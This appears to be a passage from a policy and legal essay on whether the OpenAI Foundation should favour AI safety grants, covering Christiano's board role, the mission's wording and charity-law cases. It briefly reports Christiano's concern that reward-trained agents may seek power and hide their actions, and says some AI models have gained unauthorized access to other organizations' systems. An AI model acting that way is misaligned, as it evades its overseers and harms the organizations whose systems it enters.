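The biggest change in oversight since then came in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and tested advanced models for the US government.

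According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. He is therefore the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware had required two such directors within a year of the recapitalization, and his appointment met that deadline about seven weeks early. California's slightly different wording calls for another "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed. The OpenAI Foundation's news page lists five later announcements, none of them a board appointment.

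In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he took the job because there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 15% over three years. He argued that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and each improvement would then produce better researchers, so progress could speed up enormously. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

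He believes global coordination is necessary, but that a leading developer can do a lot alone by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down when needed, sharing evidence about risks and working toward common standards. He wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". This is close to the governance-first argument, though he was explaining why he took a board seat and didn't compare it with making grants.

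Some safety researchers thought Christiano had made a mistake. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote in an online discussion that the affiliation had led researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with little integrity. He argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field, that recovering from this requires people to speak plainly about the companies, and that Christiano had in effect agreed not to. The critic resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley center where many safety researchers work, because he considered Christiano the biggest influence on its strategy.

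Others asked whether Christiano would speak up if something went wrong. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, including a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never addressed this publicly. He also said he owns no OpenAI equity. Some participants noted that he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

The critics are right to worry about silence, but in his first public statement as a director, he wrote that the company he was about to oversee was not controlling a risk that could kill most people. It matters more what he does if the committee overrules him or the company withholds information. One commenter defended the appointment because they trusted him to resign and explain why.

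Another commenter suggested a division of labor, in which some people join powerful institutions and accept limits on what they can say publicly, while others stay outside and speak freely. That is a reasonable defense of Christiano's choice, but it works only if enough capable people remain outside. His appointment has already limited his own work outside OpenAI. He is still an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but he will now recuse himself from all its model evaluations and from anything concerning OpenAI.

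### Does good governance free the grants for other causes?

Even if the safety committee's control over OpenAI matters most, safety may still deserve grants alongside health, workers and communities, because governing the company and making grants mostly use different resources. An oversight staff of 50 people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of a $1 billion annual budget. Even if that staff did ten times as much for safety as all the safety grants combined, the board would still have to choose how to spend the other 95%.

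The Foundation's control of OpenAI makes safety grants less useful only where that control can replace them. The clearest case is alignment research, which the company already has commercial reasons to fund. If the Foundation pays for the same research, it uses charitable money to cover a business expense. Not For Private Gain raises this concern about the Foundation's support for RAISE US, the job-training nonprofit, because Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to fund it from their for-profit businesses.

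Control of OpenAI can't replace work on other companies' models. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and the Foundation has no power to halt a release at either company. If OpenAI accounted for a third of the total risk, perfect governance of OpenAI wouldn't reduce the other two thirds, and might increase the risk from other companies if OpenAI's delays let a less careful one take the lead. Better testing methods, and rules that apply to every developer, could reduce risk across the industry.

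A board also cannot prove to the public that it is doing its job. Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which requires outsiders with the skill and access to verify them. OpenAI's written policies don't fully guarantee this outside verification. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release, includes work with third parties to test models and safeguards. But a narrower framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

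Outsiders also look for violations that directors have reasons not to publicize. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about following it. The accusation is unproven, but a regulator is more likely to examine such a case if someone outside the company prepares it.

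Grants and governance can also make each other more useful. If a Foundation-funded tester finds a dangerous flaw, the committee can order the company to fix it. Such testing also makes the committee less dependent on what the company's managers choose to tell it.

### Should OpenAI's money pay its watchdogs?

Many people would accept that outside safety work needs funding but not that the OpenAI Foundation should provide most of it. Recipients may hesitate to criticize OpenAI even if the Foundation never threatens them. If a testing group gets half of its $20 million budget from the Foundation, its director knows that losing the grant could mean laying off half the staff. The director might then make decisions that could each look sensible on their own, such as waiting for more evidence before publishing a bad result or studying a different company's model.

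This objection applies much more to safety than to health. An Alzheimer's laboratory will rarely discover anything that embarrasses OpenAI, but an AI tester that never does may be doing its job badly. The conflict of interest therefore gives the Foundation a reason to favor other causes, apart from how important they are.

It is hard to measure how much this matters in practice, because nobody can count the criticisms that people decided not to make. Christiano's critics testify about working for OpenAI, which is a closer tie than receiving a grant. PICO California, by contrast, took a Foundation grant and still stayed in a coalition that criticizes OpenAI. But PICO is a community group that doesn't need access to unreleased models, so it has less to lose than a testing organization.

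The problem also varies within AI safety:

| Work | Would the company pay for it? | Risk if the Foundation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes, and the Foundation could insist | Small, because other researchers can check the results |
| Tests of OpenAI's models | Partly, but it would choose the testers | Testers may delay or soften bad results |
| Research on AI laws and standards | Mostly for proposals it can live with | Researchers may avoid rules that would cost OpenAI money |
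| Watchdogs that file complaints | Almost certainly not | The public may stop trusting them |

Foundation money is least suitable for the work that most needs a funder other than OpenAI, so perhaps other donors should pay for the company's watchdogs. But if those donors don't have enough money, refusing the Foundation's could leave OpenAI with fewer critics than accepting it would, even if some of the critics it funded became more cautious.

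The Foundation could reduce the pressure by paying several years of funding upfront, so that a recipient wouldn't face a renewal decision soon after publishing a damaging report. It could also give the money to an independent body that chooses the recipients, as the company did when it contributed to the UK's Alignment Project. Recipients could protect themselves by limiting OpenAI's share of their budgets.

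None of these would stop the company from withdrawing a tester's access to models. The Foundation could use its control to require the company to guarantee access to qualified testers, including those who have published criticism, and let the safety committee review any refusal. A tester with guaranteed access and funding from another donor might be more useful than one that depended on the Foundation for both.

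## What the mission and the 2025 agreements require

Supporters of safety grants, medical research and community programs all cite OpenAI's mission, usually in its one-sentence form. That sentence comes from a legal document that OpenAI has rewritten at least once. OpenAI has also described its mission in a charter, in tax forms and in contracts with investors. Safety appears in most of these texts, but none clearly puts it ahead of other ways AI could help people.

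### How the purpose clause changed

A charity's purpose clause is the sentence in its certificate of incorporation that states what its assets are for. OpenAI's first purpose clause, from December 2015, gave its purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The copy of the certificate in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity regulator also includes a promise to make the technology open source "when applicable".

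The clause lists three activities, and safety isn't one of them. It doesn't mention AGI or humanity. Alignment research would qualify because it is research on AI technology, but so would building more powerful AI with no safety work. The Foundation's jobs program would be harder to justify, because helping laid-off workers isn't a way of developing or distributing AI.

The certificate also "irrevocably" dedicates OpenAI's property to its stated purposes, and the 2016 bylaws let it make grants for those purposes. But if OpenAI dissolved, its remaining money could go to any charitable, educational or religious nonprofit, even one with no link to AI. Lobbying can't be a substantial part of OpenAI's activities, which limits one kind of AI safety work however important the board thinks it is.

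Elsewhere in the 2017 form, OpenAI said more ambitiously that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, said in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the certificate contains the legal purpose, while the goal in the registration sounds "more aspirational".

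OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. According to the open letter from Not for Private Gain, its purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This is broader than the 2015 clause because it specifies a result but not the means, so a jobs program could fit. It is also narrower because it covers only AGI, not every technology related to AI.

The letter quotes only those words and a phrase ruling out private gain, so it doesn't show whether a list of activities follows. The Delaware Department of Justice paraphrased the mission more fully, adding "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The department said this was OpenAI's mission when it was incorporated in 2015, but the original certificate mentions neither AGI nor safety, so the department was probably summarizing the later version. In the paraphrase,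 "including" presents safe development as one way to pursue the mission, without ranking it above others.

The 2020 wording is presumably still in force, because under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified" in its certificate stays the same after the recapitalization. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission, but the memorandum doesn't require notice for changes to the Foundation's mission. California would probably hear of such a change anyway, because the two missions have to be identical.

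The best-known change of wording, the removal of "safely", has much less legal weight. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI eventually cut the word from the mission statement on its tax forms, which is separate from the purpose clause. Willison, who compared the forms year by year on his weblog, found several earlier cuts, including one in 2018 that removed a hope of openly sharing OpenAI's plans. According to The Fletcher School, "safely" was dropped from the form for 2024. The word was also absent from the part of the 2020 purpose clause that Not for Private Gain quoted, so OpenAI may just have been bringing the tax form into line with its certificate. The deletion is some evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself, but it didn't change what the Foundation's assets are for.

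### What the Charter adds

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 to explain how it would carry out the mission. The Charter's four principles are broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions.

Under the first of these, OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The phrase "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" comes from the 2017 registration, though the Nonprofit Commission attributed it to the Charter. The Charter's promise is weaker, since AGI could benefit everyone and still benefit some people far more than others.

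OpenAI commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt it. This gives good grounds for alignment grants, including grants to laboratories that work with OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also promises public goods that "help society navigate the path to AGI", a description that fits independent tests and technical standards better than an Alzheimer's dataset.

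OpenAI's most demanding safety commitment is to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This commitment puts safety ahead of winning the race to AGI, but doesn't rank it above curing disease. OpenAI also wrote that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", because it needed to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what happened.

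The Charter once had some contractual force. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which set terms for investors, put the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". It also described the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity.

Since the recapitalization, the Charter's standing has depended mainly on the attorneys general. California requires the company to publish it as a description of the principles it will use, and Delaware's summary commits the company to using them. In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the Charter isn't legally binding on the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general could still take OpenAI to court for breaking its agreements with them.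 But they applied the Charter to the company, not to the Foundation's grants. The Charter therefore doesn't set rules for the Foundation's spending, though it is good evidence of what OpenAI meant by its mission.

### What the attorneys general required

Most of the October 2025 terms concern control of the company. These are the other terms in California's memorandum that bear on the mission or on charitable assets:

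- The Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission".
- The board must make sure that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose according to its certificate.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
- Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. OpenAI must keep the office informed of its progress toward the mission.
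- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.
- OpenAI must keep working to reduce the risks that its AI poses to "teens and others".

The memorandum doesn't set a share of funding for AI safety, a list of causes, a spending schedule or a minimum for total grants. Delaware's summary of its own terms doesn't include any of these either. When Not for Private Gain reviewed both states' agreements, its comments on philanthropy cited OpenAI's announcements but no paragraph of either agreement.

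Taylor announced the $25 billion pledge the day after OpenAI signed the memorandum, which doesn't include it. OpenAI could therefore delay or redirect the money without breaking any specific term. Outsiders won't necessarily learn of such a change from the yearly report, because it has to cover the company's progress but not the Foundation's grants.

These gaps are easy to miss because officials described the deal as a victory for safety. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) summarized California's position as ensuring that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritizes safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Both statements fairly describe the rules for the company, which keep profit out of safety decisions. Those rules don't settle whether the Foundation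 should fund an alignment laboratory or an Alzheimer's dataset, because neither grant is meant to make a profit.

Safety doesn't come before everything else at the company. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider "only the Mission", and the mission includes benefits. If a new model could speed up cancer research but also carried some risk of misuse, the directors couldn't count the revenue from an early release, but on a natural reading they could count the patients it would help. Someone who wants safety first therefore can't argue that the Foundation should match the company by putting safety before its other causes.

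Jennings's statement supports both safety and other causes. She called OpenAI's mission a "public safety mission", but she also hoped its technology would bring information to underserved communities and speed up medical research. The two states emphasize different beneficiaries. Delaware treats "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries, whereas California's memorandum has a line about charitable assets that "benefit the People of California", who are about one in 200 of the world's population. That line doesn't require the Foundation to spend locally, but an official who wanted more community grants in the state could cite it.

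### The mission word by word

With no ranking in the agreements, people fall back on the sentence itself. Each part of it favors a different cause.

The word **"ensure"** in the mission favors safety and governance. OpenAI's lawyers left it out of OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) when they gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". A mission to develop AGI can be fulfilled only by building it, while a mission to ensure that AGI goes well also requires caring about what other companies build. The Charter fits the second version better, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. "Ensure" also suggests preventing failure before adding to the benefits. But no foundation can guarantee how AGI turns out, so in practice the word has to mean "make more likely", and a health or access program could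 also make it more likely that AGI benefits everyone.

**"Artificial general intelligence"** favors work on future systems over uses of today's AI, but which work it favors depends on how AGI is defined. The Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition almost implies large effects on employment, so it supports the jobs program as well as alignment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which draws attention to whether people could control them.

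Read strictly, either definition would exclude farm forecasts and most of the health program, because they use AI that nobody would call AGI. It would also exclude free access to ChatGPT for people around the world, which OpenAI's lawyers counted as delivering on the mission. A more sensible reading includes earlier AI as a step toward AGI. The Charter supports that reading, because OpenAI expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrived.

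The word **"benefits"** in the mission is a reason to favor medicine and science, because a perfectly controlled AGI that did nothing useful would be safe but would still fail the mission. This argument has a limit, though. The mission is for AGI to benefit people, which isn't quite the same as the Foundation benefiting them.

**"All of humanity"** supports wider access to AI and help for the people likely to lose out. OpenAI (2015) said "humanity as a whole" in its founding announcement, which suggests total benefit more than how that benefit is shared. Willison found that OpenAI removed "as a whole" from its tax statement in 2020. But the 2015 announcement also called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", so OpenAI cared about distribution under both wordings. "All of humanity" can also include people not yet born, who could far outnumber those alive today. For anyone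 who counts them, the phrase also supports preventing extinction.

### Three readings and four grants

Most positions on the Foundation's grants fit one of three readings of the mission:

- **Safety first.** Grants that reduce severe harm from AI come before all others. Other ways of helping people through AI can have what is left.
- **AI-related benefits.** A grant serves the mission if it helps AI do people good or protects them from its harms. Neither kind has priority.
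- **Any good paid for by AGI wealth.** Any charitable grant serves the mission, because AI earned the money.

Four possible grants illustrate the differences. The first funds an alignment laboratory, the second an open Alzheimer's dataset, and the third a local theater that uses AI to caption its plays for deaf audiences. The fourth buys malaria nets and involves no AI.

| Grant | Safety first | AI-related benefits | Any good paid for by AGI wealth |
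|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment laboratory | Yes, before the others | Yes | Yes |
| Alzheimer's dataset | Only after safety work | Yes, if it will help AI find treatments | Yes |
| Theater's AI project | Only after safety work | Yes, though it helps few people | Yes, but it would probably lose to the nets |
| Malaria nets | No | No | Yes, and probably near the front |

The alignment laboratory qualifies on every reading of the mission, which helps explain why almost nobody objects to some safety spending. But its priority depends on the reading. If the mission covers anything that does good, it gives no reason to favor the laboratory over malaria nets, and the two have to be compared by how much good they do per dollar.

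The Alzheimer's dataset qualifies as an AI-related benefit only if AI is part of the plan. The Foundation's health grants mostly meet this test. Zaremba described the Alzheimer's program as "harnessing advanced AI" against disease. Researchers could also use its data for ordinary statistics, but that side benefit doesn't disqualify it.

Under the AI-related reading, captions for one theater's audience qualify for a grant, but nets that could save children's lives do not. The restriction would also be easy to get around, because the nets would qualify if the charity used an AI model to choose which villages receive them. The reading may be right about which grants the mission covers, but it is a poor way to decide which of them should come first.

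If AI profits buy bed nets, AI has arguably benefited the children who sleep under them, but counting that as OpenAI's mission would make the purpose clause nearly empty. Any charity that owned AI shares could claim the same mission, and OpenAI would have had no reason to write AGI into its certificate. The broader reading does have some support. When OpenAI created its capped-profit business in 2019, it planned for the nonprofit to receive all returns above the cap, and its announcement, quoted in Not for Private Gain, gave the goal that "most of the value (monetary or otherwise) we create if successful benefits everyone". But Chan Loui, discussing the abandoned plan to spin off the nonprofit, said its grants would "presumably" stay within AI research even after it lost control of the company.

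OpenAI's own account best fits the AI-related reading. Taylor calls the mission "a multi-faceted endeavor", and the OpenAI Foundation's website describes each of its three programs in terms of AI. The lawyers' letter from May 2025 gives many examples of work that serves the mission, including an AI tutor at Khan Academy, an app that describes images to blind people, tools for journalists, legal updates for asylum seekers and a $50 million program with 15 research institutions. Nearly all of these use AI, and none is comparable to funding malaria nets. In the same letter, OpenAI called safety "a top priority" rather than the top priority. The lawyers were defending OpenAI against a petition, so they had reason to make the mission sound generous, but also to describe it in terms the attorneys general would accept.

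Some of the Foundation's grants fall outside this account. For example, an arts group could spend its unrestricted People-First grant on a new roof. Such a grant serves the mission only if the mission includes any kind of good, or if helping communities in general also prepares them for AI. The second argument is possible, but it would justify funding almost any local charity.

The Charter's research commitment supports the safety-first reading, as does the extra weight that both states gave safety at the company, but neither is an instruction about grants. The directors could give every dollar to alignment, independent testing and governance research without clearly violating the quoted purpose clause, the Charter or the memorandum. The same wording would also allow them to fund a great deal of medical research that uses AI. It is doubtful whether the Foundation could buy malaria nets, which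 depends on how strictly courts read purpose clauses.

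## Whether the law limits a charity's choice of causes

A court can stop a charity's directors from spending money outside its stated purpose. If two grants both fall inside the purpose, judges almost always let the directors choose between them, even when the choice looks poor. People who argue about the Foundation often confuse whether a grant is lawful with whether it is the best choice. Mowshowitz's complaint that curing disease is "highly off mission" could mean that health grants are unlawful, or only that safety grants would be better. A judge could act on the first claim but would probably dismiss the second.

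### How the law binds a charity to its purpose

OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware but runs it from California, so the law of both states matters, along with federal tax law.

Under Delaware law, a charitable corporation may use an unconditional gift only for the purposes in its certificate of incorporation, as the Supreme Court of Delaware explained in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963). A grant for any other purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. Donors can attach tighter conditions to their own gifts. A charity may then be unable to move the money to a purpose it considers more efficient or more beneficial, according to *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the Albany Law Review.

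Delaware law also sets the directors' duties. Directors must put the charity's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty) and inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care).

Federal tax law also requires a charity's founding documents to limit it to purposes such as charity, science or education, and requires the charity to operate mainly for those purposes. Insiders can't take its profits, and private parties can't get more than an incidental benefit from its work. The Internal Revenue Service can withdraw the tax exemption of a charity that breaks these rules.

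The federal tests don't help much in choosing among causes, because an alignment laboratory, an Alzheimer's dataset and a shipment of malaria nets could all pass them. The tests are stricter about who benefits. If the Foundation paid for alignment research that only the company could use, the IRS could reasonably ask whether the grant served the public or the company's shareholders.

California matters mainly because its attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Its judges treat everything a charitable corporation owns as held in trust for the purposes in its articles (California's name for the certificate of incorporation). Delaware judges don't apply trust law to unconditional gifts, because they think corporate law fits better. Both approaches confine the money to the stated purpose, and they differ mostly in how strictly a court polices the directors. A court would normally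 apply Delaware law to the directors of a Delaware corporation.

### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

The clearest example of the law limiting a charity's choice of causes is *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. In 1977, a California appeal court ruled that a Los Angeles nonprofit could not stop running its hospital and open free clinics for the poor instead.

The nonprofit had run the hospital since 1927. In 1971 it leased the building to a hospital business for 25 years, at a rent that would rise to at least $1 million a year. It planned to spend much of the rent on clinics in East and South Central Los Angeles. The attorney general objected that the nonprofit's assets were for operating a hospital.

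The trial judge approved the lease, but the appeal court ruled against the nonprofit. The judges looked first at the articles, where the nonprofit's name included the word "hospital", its first listed purpose was to run one, and clinics were never mentioned. They also considered that it had operated a hospital for over four decades, described itself that way to state, federal and county tax authorities, and raised money from the public on that basis.

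The nonprofit answered that its articles also covered medical treatment and "acts of Christian charity", and that these included clinics. The judges agreed that it could spend some of its money on clinics, but said it couldn't give up its primary purpose. It could run a hospital and keep its assets, or close the hospital and pass the assets to the successors its articles provided for.

The judges assumed the clinics were a good use of charitable money but said this didn't matter. They relied on an earlier California Supreme Court case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, in which the trustees of an osteopathic college wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. Nobody had claimed that conventional medicine was a worse subject to teach, but the court found grounds for a suit to stop the change because the college's purpose was to teach osteopathy.

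How far this applies to OpenAI depends on how specific its purpose is. It is easy to tell whether a charity still runs a hospital. The quoted part of OpenAI's 2020 purpose clause contains nothing that specific, so the Foundation has much more freedom to choose causes than the nonprofit in Los Angeles had.

The case fits OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan better than its current grants. The hospital's directors handed its core activity to a business and wanted to spend the proceeds on other good works, much as OpenAI's nonprofit would have done after giving up control of the company. Rose Chan Loui said at the time, in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, that the core of the nonprofit's purpose was to raise money "specifically so that they could guard against bad AI". If the nonprofit had sold its control and then done no work on AI safety, it would have closely resembled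 a hospital corporation that no longer ran a hospital. The Foundation's position is very different because it has kept control and has a model safety program.

The same reasoning could support requiring the Foundation to do some safety work, but not to spend a particular share of its budget on it. If a California judge decided that guarding against dangerous AI was the Foundation's primary purpose, the directors couldn't abandon that work. They could still spend a great deal on other work within the Foundation's purpose, just as the hospital could have opened clinics while keeping its wards running.

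OpenAI's old statements could also matter more in California than their legal form suggests. A judge could treat the 2017 registration as evidence of OpenAI's purpose, like the hospital's statements to tax authorities. Because the registration mentions both safe AI and widely shared benefits, supporters of safety grants and supporters of community grants could both cite it.

*Holt* raises a further problem for charities that rewrite their purposes. Deciding to drop "osteopathic" didn't protect the osteopathic trustees from a suit. OpenAI broadened its purpose clause in April 2020, after setting up the for-profit subsidiary from which the Foundation's shares derive. Someone could argue that the 2015 clause still binds this wealth, which would put the jobs program in doubt. A court is unlikely to hear that argument soon, since both attorneys general accepted the newer mission in 2025. The argument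 would matter more if the directors tried to widen the purpose again, for example to include malaria nets.

### Money that would do more good elsewhere

Even if a charity can show that its money would help more people outside its purpose, it has to ask a court before moving the money. The court would have to apply cy pres, a doctrine that lets judges redirect charitable assets when their original purpose has failed. The standard test, which Dale (1987) quotes in *The Buck Trust*, is narrow. The purpose must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor must have had a more general charitable intention. Delaware's similarly worded statute for charitable trusts, as enacted in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, applies when a purpose becomes "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment".

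The Buck case tested whether "impracticable" could mean "inefficient". Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her oil shares for charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The Internal Revenue Service allowed her estate a charitable deduction of about $11.7 million for the shares. In 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. The trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, was soon giving Marin far more than it gave the rest of the Bay Area combined. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the money in four other counties. *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, by the San Francisco Foundation, describes the aim as making grants "where needs were greatest".

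The trustee argued that the trust had grown so much, and Marin was so wealthy, that keeping the money there was inefficient. It didn't claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. Early in the trial Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about comparable needs in other counties. The trustee gave up after nearly six months and resigned, but a group of objectors who wanted the money shared more widely kept the case going. In August 1986 the judge ruled that cy pres didn't apply.

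In the case, John Simon, a Yale law professor, pointed out that most foundations match the breadth of their work to their wealth, and he asked whether Buck would have wanted to confine such an unexpected fortune to one county. The judge found that she had intended the money for Marin however much it turned out to be worth. By the judge's reasoning, a purpose that OpenAI's founders wrote for a small research lab doesn't widen just because the lab's successor is worth $167 billion.

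The ruling is a limited guide because it came from a trial court, nobody appealed it, and it concerned a trust with a geographical restriction in a will. Dale, a specialist in charity law, argues that the ruling didn't change the law, because cy pres had always been narrower than the trustee needed. Some scholars want a looser test. *Beyond Donor Intent*, for instance, argues that restrictions can become so inefficient over time that obeying a dead donor is no longer rational.

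The Foundation couldn't justify spending on malaria nets by proving that they save more lives per dollar than anything involving AI, and a safety advocate couldn't get a lawful Alzheimer's grant struck down by proving that alignment research does ten times as much good. A shortage of good safety projects wouldn't trigger cy pres either, because the Foundation could still pursue its mission in other ways.

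The settlement of the Buck case also shows that a phrase like "all of humanity" excludes few causes. It reserved 20% to 25% of the money for one to three large projects in Marin that would benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. The 21 proposals included an institute for world peace and a center to improve the water of San Francisco Bay. Judge Thompson had to compare these causes only because the settlement gave him that job.

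### What directors of a Delaware charity owe

The Delaware case *Denckla* involved a foundation with an even broader purpose than OpenAI's. It existed to promote "the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering". Its members had split into two factions, so the directors gave about 55% of its assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes. A daughter of the founder sued, but the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld the grant because the foundation's certificate of incorporation gave the board wide discretion over how to help mankind. The court said the size of the grant was a "question of degree" for the directors to decide.

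OpenAI's purpose is broader than the hospital's, because it names no particular institution, but narrower than "the well-being of mankind", because it concerns AGI. *Denckla* therefore gives good support to a board that divides its money among AI safety, medicine and jobs, and weaker support to one that ignores AI.

*Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 decision of the Supreme Court of Delaware, gives the fullest account of directors' duties. The F.M. Kirby Foundation held most of its wealth in shares of Alleghany, a company whose chairman, Fred Kirby, also ran the foundation. In 1985 the foundation swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors personally owned large stakes in Alleghany. Delaware's attorney general said the deal was unfair to the charity and asked the courts to judge it under trust law, which almost forbids trustees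 to deal with themselves.

The judges applied corporate law instead. They reasoned that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust is choosing more flexible rules. A charity's directors may make a deal in which they have a personal interest if independent directors approve it or if the interested directors can prove it is entirely fair. The court found the swap fair because the foundation had received more than it could have got from other buyers.

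The opinion also says that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The facts of the case make it unlikely that a safety advocate could turn this into a duty to make the best grants. For eleven years Kirby had left seats among the foundation's members empty, in breach of its certificate, and then secretly filled them with his wife and children. The judges left him in place because they saw no financial harm to the charity and no financial benefit to him. If he could keep his position after that, directors could keep theirs after funding an Alzheimer's dataset instead of an alignment laboratory.

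*Oberly* matters more where the Foundation's interests and the company's differ. If the Foundation bought computing time for its grantees from the company, the nine directors who sit on both boards would be on both sides of the sale, as Kirby was. The safest course would be to let Kolter and Christiano, who serve only on the Foundation's board, approve the price. Someone could question their independence, because both attend the company's board meetings as observers, but they are much better placed to approve it than the other nine.

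It would be harder to challenge the Foundation for avoiding grants that might embarrass the company. Suppose the directors refused to fund an AI watchdog because its reports could lower the company's share price. That would be a bad motive for a charity devoted to AGI going well, but the Foundation owns over a fifth of the company, so the directors could say they were protecting the charity's assets. A critic would then have to prove that this concern had displaced the mission.

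### Why judges leave the choice to directors

Delaware's courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, a principle called the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way*, a page on the state's corporate law website, presents it as central to the system. In *Oberly*, the court extended the same deference to charities and said it could not "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions".

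There are practical reasons to leave this choice to directors rather than judges. A judge who had to decide whether the Foundation gives too much to health would need to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, which experts disagree about widely, and how much another $100 million would reduce it. The judge would also have to decide how to weigh future people against patients alive now, which no evidence at a trial would settle. Directors may not know the answers either, but the certificate gives them the job of deciding.

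Lawsuits over how best to spend a charity's money also use up some of that money. About three dozen lawyers worked on the Buck trial, and the trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees. To prove that spending in Marin was inefficient, the trustee's staff had to criticize grants they had previously praised, which angered the charities that had received them. If every rejected applicant could demand such a comparison, a foundation with thousands of applicants would spend much of its time in court.

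Because courts defer to a charity's directors, the charity can do mediocre work for decades without breaking the law. But a court would look harder at a grant if directors stood to gain from it, if they approved it without learning what it was for, or if it clearly fell outside the charity's certificate of incorporation.

### Who can sue

People who benefit from a charity usually can't sue it. A patient who wants more medical research, or a researcher who thinks the Foundation neglects alignment, has the same claim as everyone else, because the mission covers all of humanity. The attorney general sues on the public's behalf. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law puts that burden on the attorney general.

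Attorneys general can also change their minds. In 1980 California's attorney general said Marin might reach a point of "charitable surplus", which encouraged people who wanted to spend Buck's money elsewhere. By the time of the trial, his office opposed spending it elsewhere.

Directors have a better chance than outsiders of bringing a challenge in court. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that the directors Kirby had removed could challenge his conduct, although they lost. A Foundation director who believed that colleagues were diverting money from the mission could probably bring a similar case. Kolter and Christiano have the fewest ties to the company and might be the most likely to sue, but either would first have to conclude that the others had broken the law, not just outvoted them on a budget.

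Donors can sometimes enforce conditions they attached to their gifts. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the parties disputed whether he had attached any.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* left undecided

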